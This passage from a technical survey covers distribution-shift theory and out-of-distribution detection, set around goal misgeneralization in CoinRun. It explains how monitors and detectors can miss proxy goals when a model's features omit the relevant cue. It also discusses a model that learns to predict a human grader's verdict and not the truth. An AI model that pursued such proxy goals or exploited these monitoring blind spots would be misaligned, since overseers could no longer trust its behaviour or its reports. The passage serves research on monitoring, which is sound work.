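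A second theorem shows that, for classes containing nested rules such as thresholds, assuming covariate shift can't make up for the lack of a small divergence either. In the simplified CoinRun, suppose the coin is always on the right in training and always on the left in deployment. The designers want the player to go to the coin in one possible world and to the wall in another. Each world has a rule that is right everywhere, so λ is 0 in both. But the training levels, rewarded actions and deployment levels are the same in both worlds, so no analysis of those data can establish which goal the designers intended, and any rule's deployment errors in the two worlds again add up to 1.

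Training and deployment share no inputs in these examples, but in practice they usually share some. Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving each missing input a tiny probability would not change the result, because a finite sample would almost never contain it. They also point out that when possible inputs far outnumber sampled ones, the same input rarely appears in both samples. Almost any pattern of answers is then compatible with covariate shift.

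Reweighting the training data to resemble the deployment data, a common remedy for covariate shift, runs into the same problem. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Deployment inputs all lie above 0.9. The best threshold rule for training outputs 0 for everything above 0.7, so it is wrong on every deployment input. Giving more weight to training inputs above 0.9 corrects all of these errors. But if the right answer above 0.9 has changed to 0 in deployment, the original rule is right on every deployment input and the reweighted rule is wrong on every one. The learner has the same data in both cases, so the data can't show whether reweighting will help or hurt.

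### Structure that would be enough

Real tasks are rarely this extreme. The simplest helpful assumption is that H contains the true rule. Under covariate shift, λ is then 0, so a small HΔH-divergence guarantees low deployment error for a rule that fits the training data. But a class rich enough to contain the true rule for a complicated task usually has a large divergence too, as with the new scenery in CoinRun.

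Another option is to assume that training covers deployment. The weight ratio C is the smallest ratio of an input's probability in training to its probability in deployment, though the formal definition uses sets of inputs. In the original CoinRun training, C was 0 because levels with a moved coin never occurred. If 2% of training levels have randomly placed coins and all deployment levels do, C is at least 0.02. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that randomizing such a small share of levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralization.

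Even with coverage, a learner without deployment labels can need an enormous number of examples. Ben-David and Urner prove this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, even for cases where one of two constant rules, "always 0" or "always 1", is perfect in deployment. Suppose half of all inputs have the answer 1 and half have the answer 0, with no pattern to which is which, and deployment draws only inputs that share one answer. Training draws on both halves equally, so C is ½. A single labeled deployment example would show which rule is right. Without one, the learner needs some input to appear in both the labeled training sample and the unlabeled deployment sample. As in the birthday problem, that takes a number of examples on the order of the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, the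 theorem shows that the learner needs at least 870 trillion examples to reach an error of at most 10% with 90% confidence.

If we also assume smoothness, meaning that inputs with different right answers are never very close together, learning becomes possible without any deployment data. The learner can copy the answer of the nearest training example. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Even for points in a unit square, with opposite answers at least 0.1 apart, C at ½ and the same accuracy and confidence, Redko and colleagues' formula requires about 1.4 trillion training examples. Smoothness is also a questionable assumption for proxy goals, since moving a coin by two tiles can reverse the right action.

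Knowing what causes the shift may be more useful. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) models shifts as interventions in the process that generates the data. If the interventions affect only a few dimensions, labeled training data and unlabeled deployment data help identify everything the two settings share. Identifying the rest still requires deployment labels, but a few can be enough.

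Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, analyze the average case instead of the worst case by putting a probability distribution over combinations of training distribution, deployment distribution and correct rule. They find that any learner's expected error has a lower bound, set by how uncertain the deployment labels remain given the data. If the data leave a 70% chance that the designers want the coin and a 30% chance that they want the wall, no learner can expect an error rate below 30% on levels where the two goals differ. A monitor could do better only with some further reason to favor one goal.

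### Distance measured on a model's own features

Monitors often measure distance on a model's internal features instead of the raw inputs. In the interval example by Zhao and colleagues, the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution of features, so the measured distance is 0. But inputs with the same features have opposite correct answers in training and deployment, so the better a rule fits the training data, the worse it does in deployment. A representation that maps every input to the same value would also make every distance 0, but someone would notice because it would fail in training. The representation in the interval example keeps all the information needed for training, so training performance would not reveal the problem.

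An agent that has learned to run to the wall needs to represent the wall and the obstacles, but it can earn the training reward without representing the coin separately. If its features omit the coin, a level with a moved coin has the same features as a training level, and the measured distance is 0. The monitor would then miss the shift for this agent, which has the proxy goal, but could detect it for an agent that has learned the intended goal of going to the coin, because that agent must represent the coin's position. How often real networks discard such information is an empirical question, and they may well keep a lot that they don't use.

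Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on a special construction. If the features have the same distribution in training and deployment, any rule that reads only the features outputs each action equally often in both. Suppose heading right is correct in every training level but in only half of the deployment levels. The rule's training and deployment error rates must then add up to at least 0.5. The theorem extends this to features that are merely close:

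err_S(h) + err_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²

Here d_labels is the distance between the frequencies of right answers in training and deployment, and d_features is the distance between the feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_features.

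The proof uses the fact that processing features can't move two distributions further apart, so the frequencies of the rule's outputs in training and deployment differ by at most d_features. In each setting, the distance between the frequencies of the rule's outputs and those of the right answers is at most the square root of the error rate. The triangle inequality then gives d_labels ≤ √err_S + d_features + √err_T for the distance between the frequencies of right answers in training and deployment, and the bound follows by algebra.

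The bound is loose. It gives about 0.16 in the example with half the levels, where direct counting gives 0.5. In the interval example, the errors add up to 1 but the bound gives 0, because half of the right answers are 1 in both settings. The effect still appears in practice. Zhao and colleagues used the method of Ganin and colleagues to train networks on three datasets of handwritten and printed digits, which contain the digits in different proportions. In all four pairings they plot, accuracy on the new dataset rose rapidly in the first few iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept rising.

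Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) split deployment error exactly into training error, the change in the distribution of the features, and the change in the right answers for given features. Without deployment labels, a monitor can measure the first two but not the third. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* makes the related point that training a model to reduce the measurable terms of an error bound can increase the remaining term without limit.

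Distances on features would be reliable under some assumptions. Gulrajani and Hashimoto's *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation* assumes that a correct one-to-one map between training and deployment inputs exists, and studies when the data determine it. For linear maps, weak conditions on the data's third moments, which measure how lopsided the data are, can be enough. In the interval example, both sets of inputs are evenly spread, so one interval can be matched to the other equally well by sliding it or by flipping it, but only the flip preserves the right answers. If the inputs were lopsided, with more of them at one end, only one of the two maps would fit.

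Another promising assumption is that some features have the same distribution for each right answer in every setting. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components (2023)* gives guarantees on deployment error for an algorithm that finds such features, including in some cases beyond covariate shift. It also shows how these features can fix methods that match feature distributions when those methods fail because a feature's relation to the right answer has reversed. This approach would be of little use with the original CoinRun data, though, because the coin and the wall were together in every level.

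### No detector can catch every possible shift

An OOD detector usually learns from familiar inputs alone, yet it has to flag shifted inputs of a kind nobody specified in advance. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a necessary condition for learning to do this. For any mixture of familiar and shifted inputs, the lowest error that one detector can reach must equal the weighted average of the lowest errors reachable on each kind alone. This condition fails when the two distributions overlap, meaning that both can produce the same input. A detector can avoid all errors on familiar inputs by flagging nothing, or all errors on shifted inputs by flagging everything, but no detector can be right about a shared input in both cases.

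Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility when the two distributions never overlap, provided that there are infinitely many possible inputs and the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension and meets some further conditions. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose there are 200,000 possible inputs, of which a random half are familiar and the rest are shifted, and a detector trains on 1,000 of the familiar ones. At least 99% of the familiar inputs are still new to it, and it has no way to tell them from the shifted ones. Averaged over all ways of choosing the familiar half, any detector's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 0.99, compared with 1 for flagging inputs at random.

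More training data would solve that case, but the same problem would return with a larger set of possible inputs. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that works for every pair of distributions, so the counting argument rules it out. Non-uniform learnability is much easier to achieve because the necessary sample size can depend on the distributions. If there is some gap between the familiar and the shifted inputs, a detector can flag any input that is more than a threshold distance from its nearest training example, and slowly lower that threshold as its sample grows. In a bounded space of inputs, it will eventually make almost no errors.

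Eventual detection is of limited use for monitoring, because without knowing the size of the gap in advance, nobody can tell when the sample is large enough. Detection could be guaranteed if the gap had a known minimum size and the familiar inputs were well covered. Assuming such a minimum may be realistic for large changes such as a broken camera, but a moved coin alters only a few pixels. Knowing which shifts to expect would also help, but a developer who expects moved coins can add them to training.

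### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove an impossibility result about goals. They represent an environment as a causal model and a distribution shift as a change in how some of its variables behave. An agent has a policy for each distribution, and a utility function U scores the outcomes that the designers reward in training.

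A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and another utility function, Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U. An agent's goal misgeneralizes on new distributions if its policies are optimal for U throughout training, but on the new distributions they are optimal for Ũ and score very badly on U. This definition is stricter than those of Langosco and colleagues or Shah and colleagues because it requires the agent to pursue the wrong goal perfectly.

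They assume in Lemma 1 that training may produce any agent whose policies are optimal for U under the training distributions. They then show that if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, training may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that optimizes Ũ everywhere. Training may produce this agent because the ambiguity makes it optimal for U in training too, but it does very badly by U under some other distribution because Ũ diverges from U.

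The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions. It shows that misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely, and it does not involve any distance between the training and new distributions. It also requires exact ambiguity, so it no longer applies if training includes even a few levels with moved coins, because running to the wall is then not optimal in every training level. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues tolerates a few such levels and so covers more realistic cases.

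Friedl and colleagues then apply the lemma to honesty. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who is right about every training example. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward in training, but they give different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If training does not favor one equally capable agent over another, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent predicts the engineer's verdict, because that now earns more reward than saying whether the code is correct.

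Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the most unusual inputs and checking the model on those. In this example, the check would find no problem, because the engineer would label the subtly broken code as correct and the model would agree. So deployment labels are useful only if the person who supplies them can tell which answer is right.

Indifference is the lemma's most doubtful assumption. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the biased math problems produced the proxy goal in some models but not in others. The lemma would not apply to a developer who knew which goal a training process favors, but unlabeled deployment inputs contain no information about that. The theorem on honesty covers only training that responds to the agent's behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, could supply another kind of feedback.

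## Tests that certify a deployment distribution or refuse

The impossibility theorems concern learners that must always output a rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) drop that requirement in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their learner still gets labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs, but it may reject the deployment data instead of giving a rule, and the rejection serves as the warning. They call this TDS learning.

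The learner has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its rule has a deployment error of at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

A learner could be sound by always rejecting or complete by always accepting, so the difficulty is in being both. The basic version assumes that some rule in H is right on every input in training and deployment, which makes λ zero, but it assumes nothing about which inputs occur in deployment. If the coin is always on the right in training and always on the left in deployment, a TDS learner can reject.

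Completeness is a weak condition because it applies only when there is no shift. A TDS learner can reject any number of harmless shifts and still satisfy the definition.

### The disagreement region

The simplest TDS algorithm looks for inputs on which rules that fit the training data give different answers, since the training data don't determine the right answer there. These inputs form the disagreement region. More exactly, given a rule f and a small number ε′, an input is in the region if H contains two rules that disagree on it and each disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε′ of training inputs. The algorithm has five steps.

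1. Choose ε′ small enough that the region will contain at most ε/2 of the training probability. How small depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, which is the largest ratio of the region's training probability to ε′. The requirement is ε′θ ≤ ε/2.
2. Find the rule in H with the fewest errors on the training examples, and call it g.
3. Work out the disagreement region around g. This step uses no deployment data.
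4. Count the deployment inputs that fall in the region. If they make up more than ε/2 of the sample, reject.
5. Otherwise, accept and output g.

With enough training examples, the true rule disagrees with g on at most ε′ of training inputs, so it is one of the rules that define the region. Outside the region, all those rules give the same answer, so g must be right there. All of its errors on the deployment sample are therefore inside the region, which contains at most ε/2 of the sample. A large enough sample keeps the error on the whole deployment distribution within another ε/2, which proves soundness. Completeness follows from step 1, because without a shift few deployment inputs fall in the region. (As published, the cutoff in step 4 leaves no room for sampling error, but a somewhat smaller ε′ fixes that.)

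The share of deployment inputs in the region measures how far deployment is from training. It excludes rules that the training data have already ruled out, whereas the HΔH-divergence considers every pair of rules in H.

### A threshold on a line

Suppose that each input is a number, and that the right answer is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 above it. There are 300 training inputs, spread at random between 0 and 1. The highest one labeled 0 is 0.598 and the lowest one labeled 1 is 0.604. Every threshold that fits the data is in the gap between them, which is about as wide as one would expect with 300 points. The learner sets its threshold at the top of the gap, 0.604. It tolerates a deployment error of 5%, so it rejects if more than 2.5% of deployment inputs fall in the gap. (The formal algorithm would use a somewhat wider strip.)

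In deployment A, all the inputs are between 5 and 6. In deployment B, the inputs that used to fall between 0.55 and 0.65 are now spread evenly over the gap, and the rest are unchanged.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (0 to 2) | 2 | 0.19 |
| HΔH-divergence (0 to 2) | 2 | 0.19 |
| Wasserstein distance | 5 | 0.002 |
| Share of inputs in the gap | 0% | 10% |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
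| Possible error of the learned rule | 0% | 0% to 10% |

Deployment A shares no inputs with training, and all three general distances are far larger for A than for B. But every threshold in the gap assigns 1 to every input in A, so the learned rule makes no errors there. In B, most inputs have not moved, and the others have moved by at most about 0.05. But if the true threshold is at the bottom of the gap, the learned rule is wrong on all the inputs that moved there.

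The certificate also becomes more precise with more data. If none of 1,000 deployment inputs falls in the gap, we can be 95% confident that the rule is wrong on at most about 0.3% of deployment inputs.

All this depends on the right answers following a threshold. If they returned to 0 above 2, the learner would still accept deployment A, and its rule would be wrong on every input in A. The learner would have rejected A if H had also contained rules that output 1 only between two cutoffs, because some of those rules fit the training data and output 0 between 5 and 6.

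### The coin and the wall

If H contains only the coin rule and the wall rule, both fit the original CoinRun training data, so the disagreement region is exactly the set of distinguishing levels. A TDS learner that tolerates a 5% error rate accepts any amount of new scenery but rejects a deployment in which the coin has moved to the left in 10% of levels. This comes closer to what we need to warn of goal misgeneralization than any distance between the inputs alone.

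Like the divergences, it does not show which goal the agent has learned, so the learner rejects the deployment for a coin-seeking agent too. If training includes enough levels with moved coins to push the wall rule's error rate above ε′, the region is empty and the learner accepts every deployment.

The choice of H matters as much here as it did for the divergences. If H includes the odd rule of turning left in new scenery, every level with new scenery is in the region, and the learner rejects them all. Making H too small is worse. If H contains the wall rule and "always head right" but not the coin rule, its members never disagree in the simplified game, so the region is empty. The learner would then certify a deployment in which the coin is always on the left, and the agent would fail in every level. H must therefore include the intended rule, which is hard to ensure when nobody can write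 down the goal.

Some failures remain even with a good choice of H. At a 5% tolerance, the learner accepts a deployment where 2% of levels have moved coins, although a wall-seeking agent fails in all of those levels. The guarantee is also weak if the right action changes while the levels look the same, because completeness requires the learner to accept when the inputs have not shifted. Klivans and colleagues use this to prove that no TDS learner can guarantee an error much below λ in general. Their proof again uses two worlds with identical data and opposite answers in deployment. The learner must accept in the world where nothing has changed, so it also accepts in the other, which it cannot tell apart from the first.

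### Which rules the guarantees cover

The disagreement region is easy to find on a line, but in many dimensions it can be hard to find and hard to keep small. A halfspace is a threshold in d dimensions. It multiplies each of the input's d numbers by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a cutoff. Suppose a halfspace outputs 1 only for inputs so far out in one direction that training almost never includes any. The training labels are then all 0, so they can't be used to find the direction. A large share of ordinary inputs are far out in some direction. These inputs all fall in the disagreement region, and shrinking it would take exponentially many examples.

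Klivans and colleagues handle such cases by comparing moments, which are averages of products of a few of the input's numbers. If the deployment moments closely match those of the training distribution, few deployment inputs can be far out in any direction, and always answering 0 is safe. Combining the two methods gives a learner for halfspaces that runs in time d^O(log 1/ε), where the O hides constant factors, when the training inputs have a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. But some classes need too many examples to be learned in practice. For convex sets, any TDS learner with an error of at most 10% needs 2^(0.04d) training or deployment examples once d is large enough. For d = 1,000, this formula gives about a trillion.

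Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to more classes and made it less prone to reject harmless shifts. They use a localized discrepancy, which holds the learned rule g fixed and compares it only with rules in some neighborhood of g:

localized discrepancy = max [dis_T(g, f) − dis_S(g, f)], where f ranges over the neighborhood.

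If training guarantees that the true rule is in the neighborhood, a small localized discrepancy is enough to certify g. A smaller neighborhood makes testing easier but training harder. The table gives their running times when the training inputs are Gaussian or, for circuits, strings of random bits. "Balanced" means that neither answer is too rare in training, and poly means some fixed power of the quantities in brackets.

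| Class of rules | Training time | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on quadratic formulas | d^Õ(1/ε⁹) | Same order |
| Circuits with s gates in t layers | d^(O(log(s/ε))^O(t)) | Same order |
| Balanced convex sets that depend on k dimensions | poly(d) × 2^poly(k/ε) | poly(d) × (k/ε)^O(k) |
| Balanced intersections of k halfspaces | poly(d) × e^O(k⁵/ε) | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |

The learner for intersections of halfspaces is the most relevant one for monitoring. It accepts any deployment distribution that is not too spread out or too concentrated in any direction. Such a distribution can be very far from the training distribution, for example because it has several separate clusters or many more extreme values than a bell curve. The test counts how many deployment inputs are close to the boundary of the learned rule and checks that few are very far out. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove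 that a rule close to g on the training distribution can differ from g only near the boundary or very far out, so no deployment distribution can pass the test if the two rules disagree on many of its inputs. The region where the rules can differ is the gap in the threshold example, extended to many dimensions.

Testing takes little compute for this class, but the upper bound on training time is very large. With two halfspaces and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor in that bound is about 10¹³⁹, ignoring an unspecified constant in the exponent. Practical methods may be much faster, but the guarantees are still far from the systems people deploy.

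The results for neural networks have the same problem. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for them. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (smooth on-off switches), the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further condition on their spread. For a broader class of networks, the running time includes the factor 2^Õ(k^1.5 × 2^(t−1)/ε), where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With two hidden layers (t = 3), 100 neurons in the first and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 2^40,000, again without the hidden constants. Large language models have dozens of layers, each with many thousands of neurons.

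Some restriction on the training distribution seems unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, which rejects individual inputs instead of whole batches. A PQ learner may reject at most a fraction ε of training inputs, and may accept and misclassify at most a fraction ε of deployment inputs. If the TDS learner rejects a batch of m inputs, it has distinguished deployment from training, and this gives a way to identify which of the two a single input came from slightly better than chance, with an advantage on the order of 1/m. Repeating this on smaller and smaller parts of the input space isolates the regions that contain mostly deployment inputs, and the PQ learner rejects those.

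Researchers already had strong evidence that PQ learning is intractable even for halfspaces, so there is now strong evidence that TDS learning is too when nothing is assumed about the training inputs. Learning halfspaces becomes tractable if the learner can ask for the correct answer on inputs of its choice before it sees the deployment data. In CoinRun, that would be like asking the designers what the agent should do when the coin is on the left, which would immediately settle which goal they intended.

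Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, changes what the learner tries to achieve. The shift multiaccuracy error of a rule h is

SMAE(h) = max [dis_T(h, f) − err_S(f)], where f ranges over H.

SMAE(h) is small if h agrees in deployment with every rule that did well in training. Computing it requires no deployment labels, and the deployment error of h is at most SMAE(h) + λ. Suppose the coin moves to the left in a fraction q of deployment levels, so the coin and wall rules disagree on those levels. Both rules have a training error of 0, so the wall rule has an SMAE of q. An agent that picked left or right at random on those levels would disagree with each rule on half of them, for an SMAE of q/2. No agent can do better, since it must disagree with one of the rules on each of those levels. Hedging between the goals consistent with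 training therefore gives the lowest SMAE. The bound still includes λ, though. Stavropoulos also proves that for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, a large family of algorithms needs a running time of at least d^Ω(1/ε) to meet this standard.

### Error bounds from disagreement discrepancy

For real networks, researchers have kept the idea of looking for disagreement and replaced the proofs with assumptions that they can check by experiment. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start with a trained model h and train a second one, the critic, to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates:

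Δ(h, critic) = dis_T(h, critic) − dis_S(h, critic).

If one puts the true answers in place of the critic, this is exactly how much the error of h rises in deployment. The true answers are unknown there, but nobody chose them to make h look bad, whereas the critic is trained to do just that. So Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true answers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

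err_T(h) ≤ (error of h on the training sample) + (measured Δ) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of training and deployment inputs in the samples. With 1,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the last term adds about 11 percentage points. The assumption is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error, as they acknowledge, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

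They tested it on 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs and medical slides. The critic was a linear rule that used either the network's internal features or only its logits, the scores it gives to each possible answer. For networks trained by ordinary methods, the bound from the logits was at least as high as the true error in 98.9% of cases, and was off by 15 percentage points on average. Four existing methods were off by only 7 to 11 points on average, but their estimates were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. With the internal features, the bound was at least as high as the true error in every case, but was off by 28 points on average.

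The method did worse on networks trained to make training and deployment features look alike, as Ganin and colleagues do. For these networks, the bound from the logits held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this, because such training removes the differences that a critic depends on.

The same weakness matters for proxy goals. If the coin's position is readable from the agent's features, a linear critic can find the coin rule, and its discrepancy with the wall rule is q, the correct value. If the features omit the coin, the bound can be close to zero even though the agent fails whenever the coin moves. Any distance measured on those features has the same problem. The benchmarks contain mostly changes of setting, image quality or subcategory, so a 98.9% success rate on them is only weak evidence of success on shifts that separate a proxy goal from the intended one.

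Critics can also fail because of how researchers train them. A count of disagreements gives no gradient to follow, so researchers optimize a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that even perfectly optimizing the usual substitutes may not produce the critic that disagrees most, which would make the bound too low. Their replacement avoids this problem given unlimited data, and it gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases they tested. *ODD* (2025) adjusts the method for overlap between training and deployment inputs and adds λ back to the bound for cases where the right answers change.

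### Tests for harmful shift

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a test for operators who may only want to know whether to take a model out of service. The Detectron also trains critics. Each critic must classify the training data as well as the original model does while disagreeing with it on as many inputs as possible in a small deployment batch. The loss gives the deployment inputs so little weight that disagreeing on the whole batch reduces it less than classifying one more training example correctly. Up to five critics are trained in sequence, each concentrating on inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with the model.

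Flexible critics can disagree with the model even without a shift, so the researchers repeat the procedure on 100 held-out batches of training data, each the same size as the deployment batch. They raise an alarm only if disagreement on the deployment batch is above the 95th percentile of those runs. A second version compares the spread of predictions from the model and its critics. The table shows how often this version detected a shift, next to the best of the seven other methods in each column.

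| Dataset | Detectron, 10 inputs | Best other, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Best other, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of familiar objects | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Lymph-node slides from other hospitals | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

Detecting a shift from ten inputs would be a great improvement for a system that can do harm quickly. But all three shifts lowered the models' accuracy, so the experiments do not show how the test behaves when a shift is harmless. The 5% limit on false alarms applies only to data that have not shifted at all. The accompanying theorem also proves only that excess disagreement implies a shift in the inputs, not that the shift does harm.

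*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) illustrates how a false alarm can arise. The deployment inputs move to one side, where the model still classifies them all correctly. The test raises an alarm anyway, because a critic can draw a different boundary that fits the training data and cuts through the new inputs. New scenery in CoinRun poses the same problem, with the critic corresponding to the odd rule that turns left in that scenery. Limiting what critics can learn would reduce such alarms, but could also prevent critics from finding the intended rule.

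*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that tries to avoid both missing harmful shifts and raising alarms over harmless ones. D3M trains the model's last layer to represent a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. It then draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's average prediction. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with batches from the training distribution. Once the model is in use, D3M doesn't need the training data or any retraining. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, under assumptions about the shift and the right answers. They list six earlier methods, including the Detectron and Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, and credit none of them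 with a guarantee of ignoring harmless shifts.

The savings come from varying only the last layer, which makes the alternatives less diverse. Nguyen and colleagues report that the sampled predictions mostly agreed with the average prediction, so they added randomness to increase disagreement. All the alternatives also share the features the rest of the network computes, so D3M has the same blind spot as a linear critic. Adding randomness to the outputs does not remove it.

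## How shift detectors score inputs, and why they err

The disagreement tests train extra models or layers for monitoring. Most OOD detectors need less compute because they can often score inputs with a model that already exists. Developers usually set the detector's threshold using only familiar data, so that the detector accepts 95% of it.

### Scores from a model's outputs

A classifier's last step is to turn its logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_i). Three common scores use these numbers:

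- maximum softmax probability (MSP) = max p_c
- entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c
- energy = −ln Σ exp(f_i)

Detectors treat a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), high entropy or high energy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed MSP as a simple starting point in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that softmax probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence.

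Maximum softmax probability (MSP) errs partly because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The logits (12, 5, 4) and (7, 0, −1) both give an MSP of 0.999, but their energies are −12.0 and −7.0. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) shows a real case in which a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.2 and −7.1. The paper also derives the relation ln MSP = energy + maximum logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel and MSP loses information.

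For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, switching from MSP to energy lowered the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. The miss rate here is FPR@95 with familiar inputs as the positives, so it is the share of shifted images that a detector accepts. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92.

### Distances between features

Other detectors use the features f(x) that a network computes just before its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the mean μ_c of the training features in each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, then compute

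squared Mahalanobis distance = min (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c), where c ranges over the classes.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each direction in units of its usual variation. A step of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.04 where it is 10.

This distance is a natural choice if the features in each class follow a bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and found that they do not follow one. Their method, which does not assume a bell curve, scales every feature vector to length 1 and scores an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training input, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the miss rates they report for one CIFAR-10 network.

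| Score | House numbers | Textures | Scenes | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| Energy | 54% | 55% | 43% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9% | 23% | 84% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbors | 28% | 27% | 48% | 29% |

Energy and Mahalanobis distance have the same average but fail on different shifts. Someone who doesn't know what shift to expect can't tell from the averages which to use.

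### One-class and density models

A one-class model needs only familiar examples, without class labels, so it is easier to apply to agents. The best known is Deep SVDD (support vector data description), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. It trains a network φ to map familiar inputs close to a fixed point c by minimizing the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² plus a penalty on large weights. The score of a new input is ‖φ(x) − c‖². A network that mapped every input to c would reduce every training distance to zero but detect nothing, so the design has to rule that out. Researchers have tried Deep SVDD on CoinRun.

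Density models estimate p(x), the probability of the input itself, and flag improbable inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that likelihood alone cannot identify the training data or inputs like it. Models trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs they trained on. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images rather than their content.

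Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced such failures to the background of the inputs and proposed subtracting it:

log-likelihood ratio = ln p(x) − ln p_background(x).

Suppose the background of a familiar image contributes −900 to its log-likelihood and the object contributes −100. A shifted image has a plainer background, which contributes −500, and a stranger object, which contributes −300. The total log-likelihoods are −1,000 and −800, so the shifted image appears more familiar. Subtracting the background's contribution leaves −100 and −300, which correctly ranks the familiar image higher. This method improved detection on images and genetic sequences.

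In CoinRun, such a ratio could discount new scenery, but only if the background model captures the scenery and leaves out the coin's position. So someone has to decide which parts of a level matter, and they have little reason to include the coin's position if they don't suspect a proxy goal.

### Tests on batches of images

Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of testing whether a whole batch has shifted. Each method first compresses the images and then runs a two-sample test. One option was MMD on all the compressed dimensions together. Another was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each dimension, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

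Z = max |F_S(z) − F_T(z)|, where z ranges over all values.

To correct for running K tests, one per dimension, they declared a shift only if the smallest p-value was below 0.05/K. They simulated ten kinds of shift on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, including added noise, rotations and missing classes. The table shows how often four of the methods detected these shifts.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
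|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on a label classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
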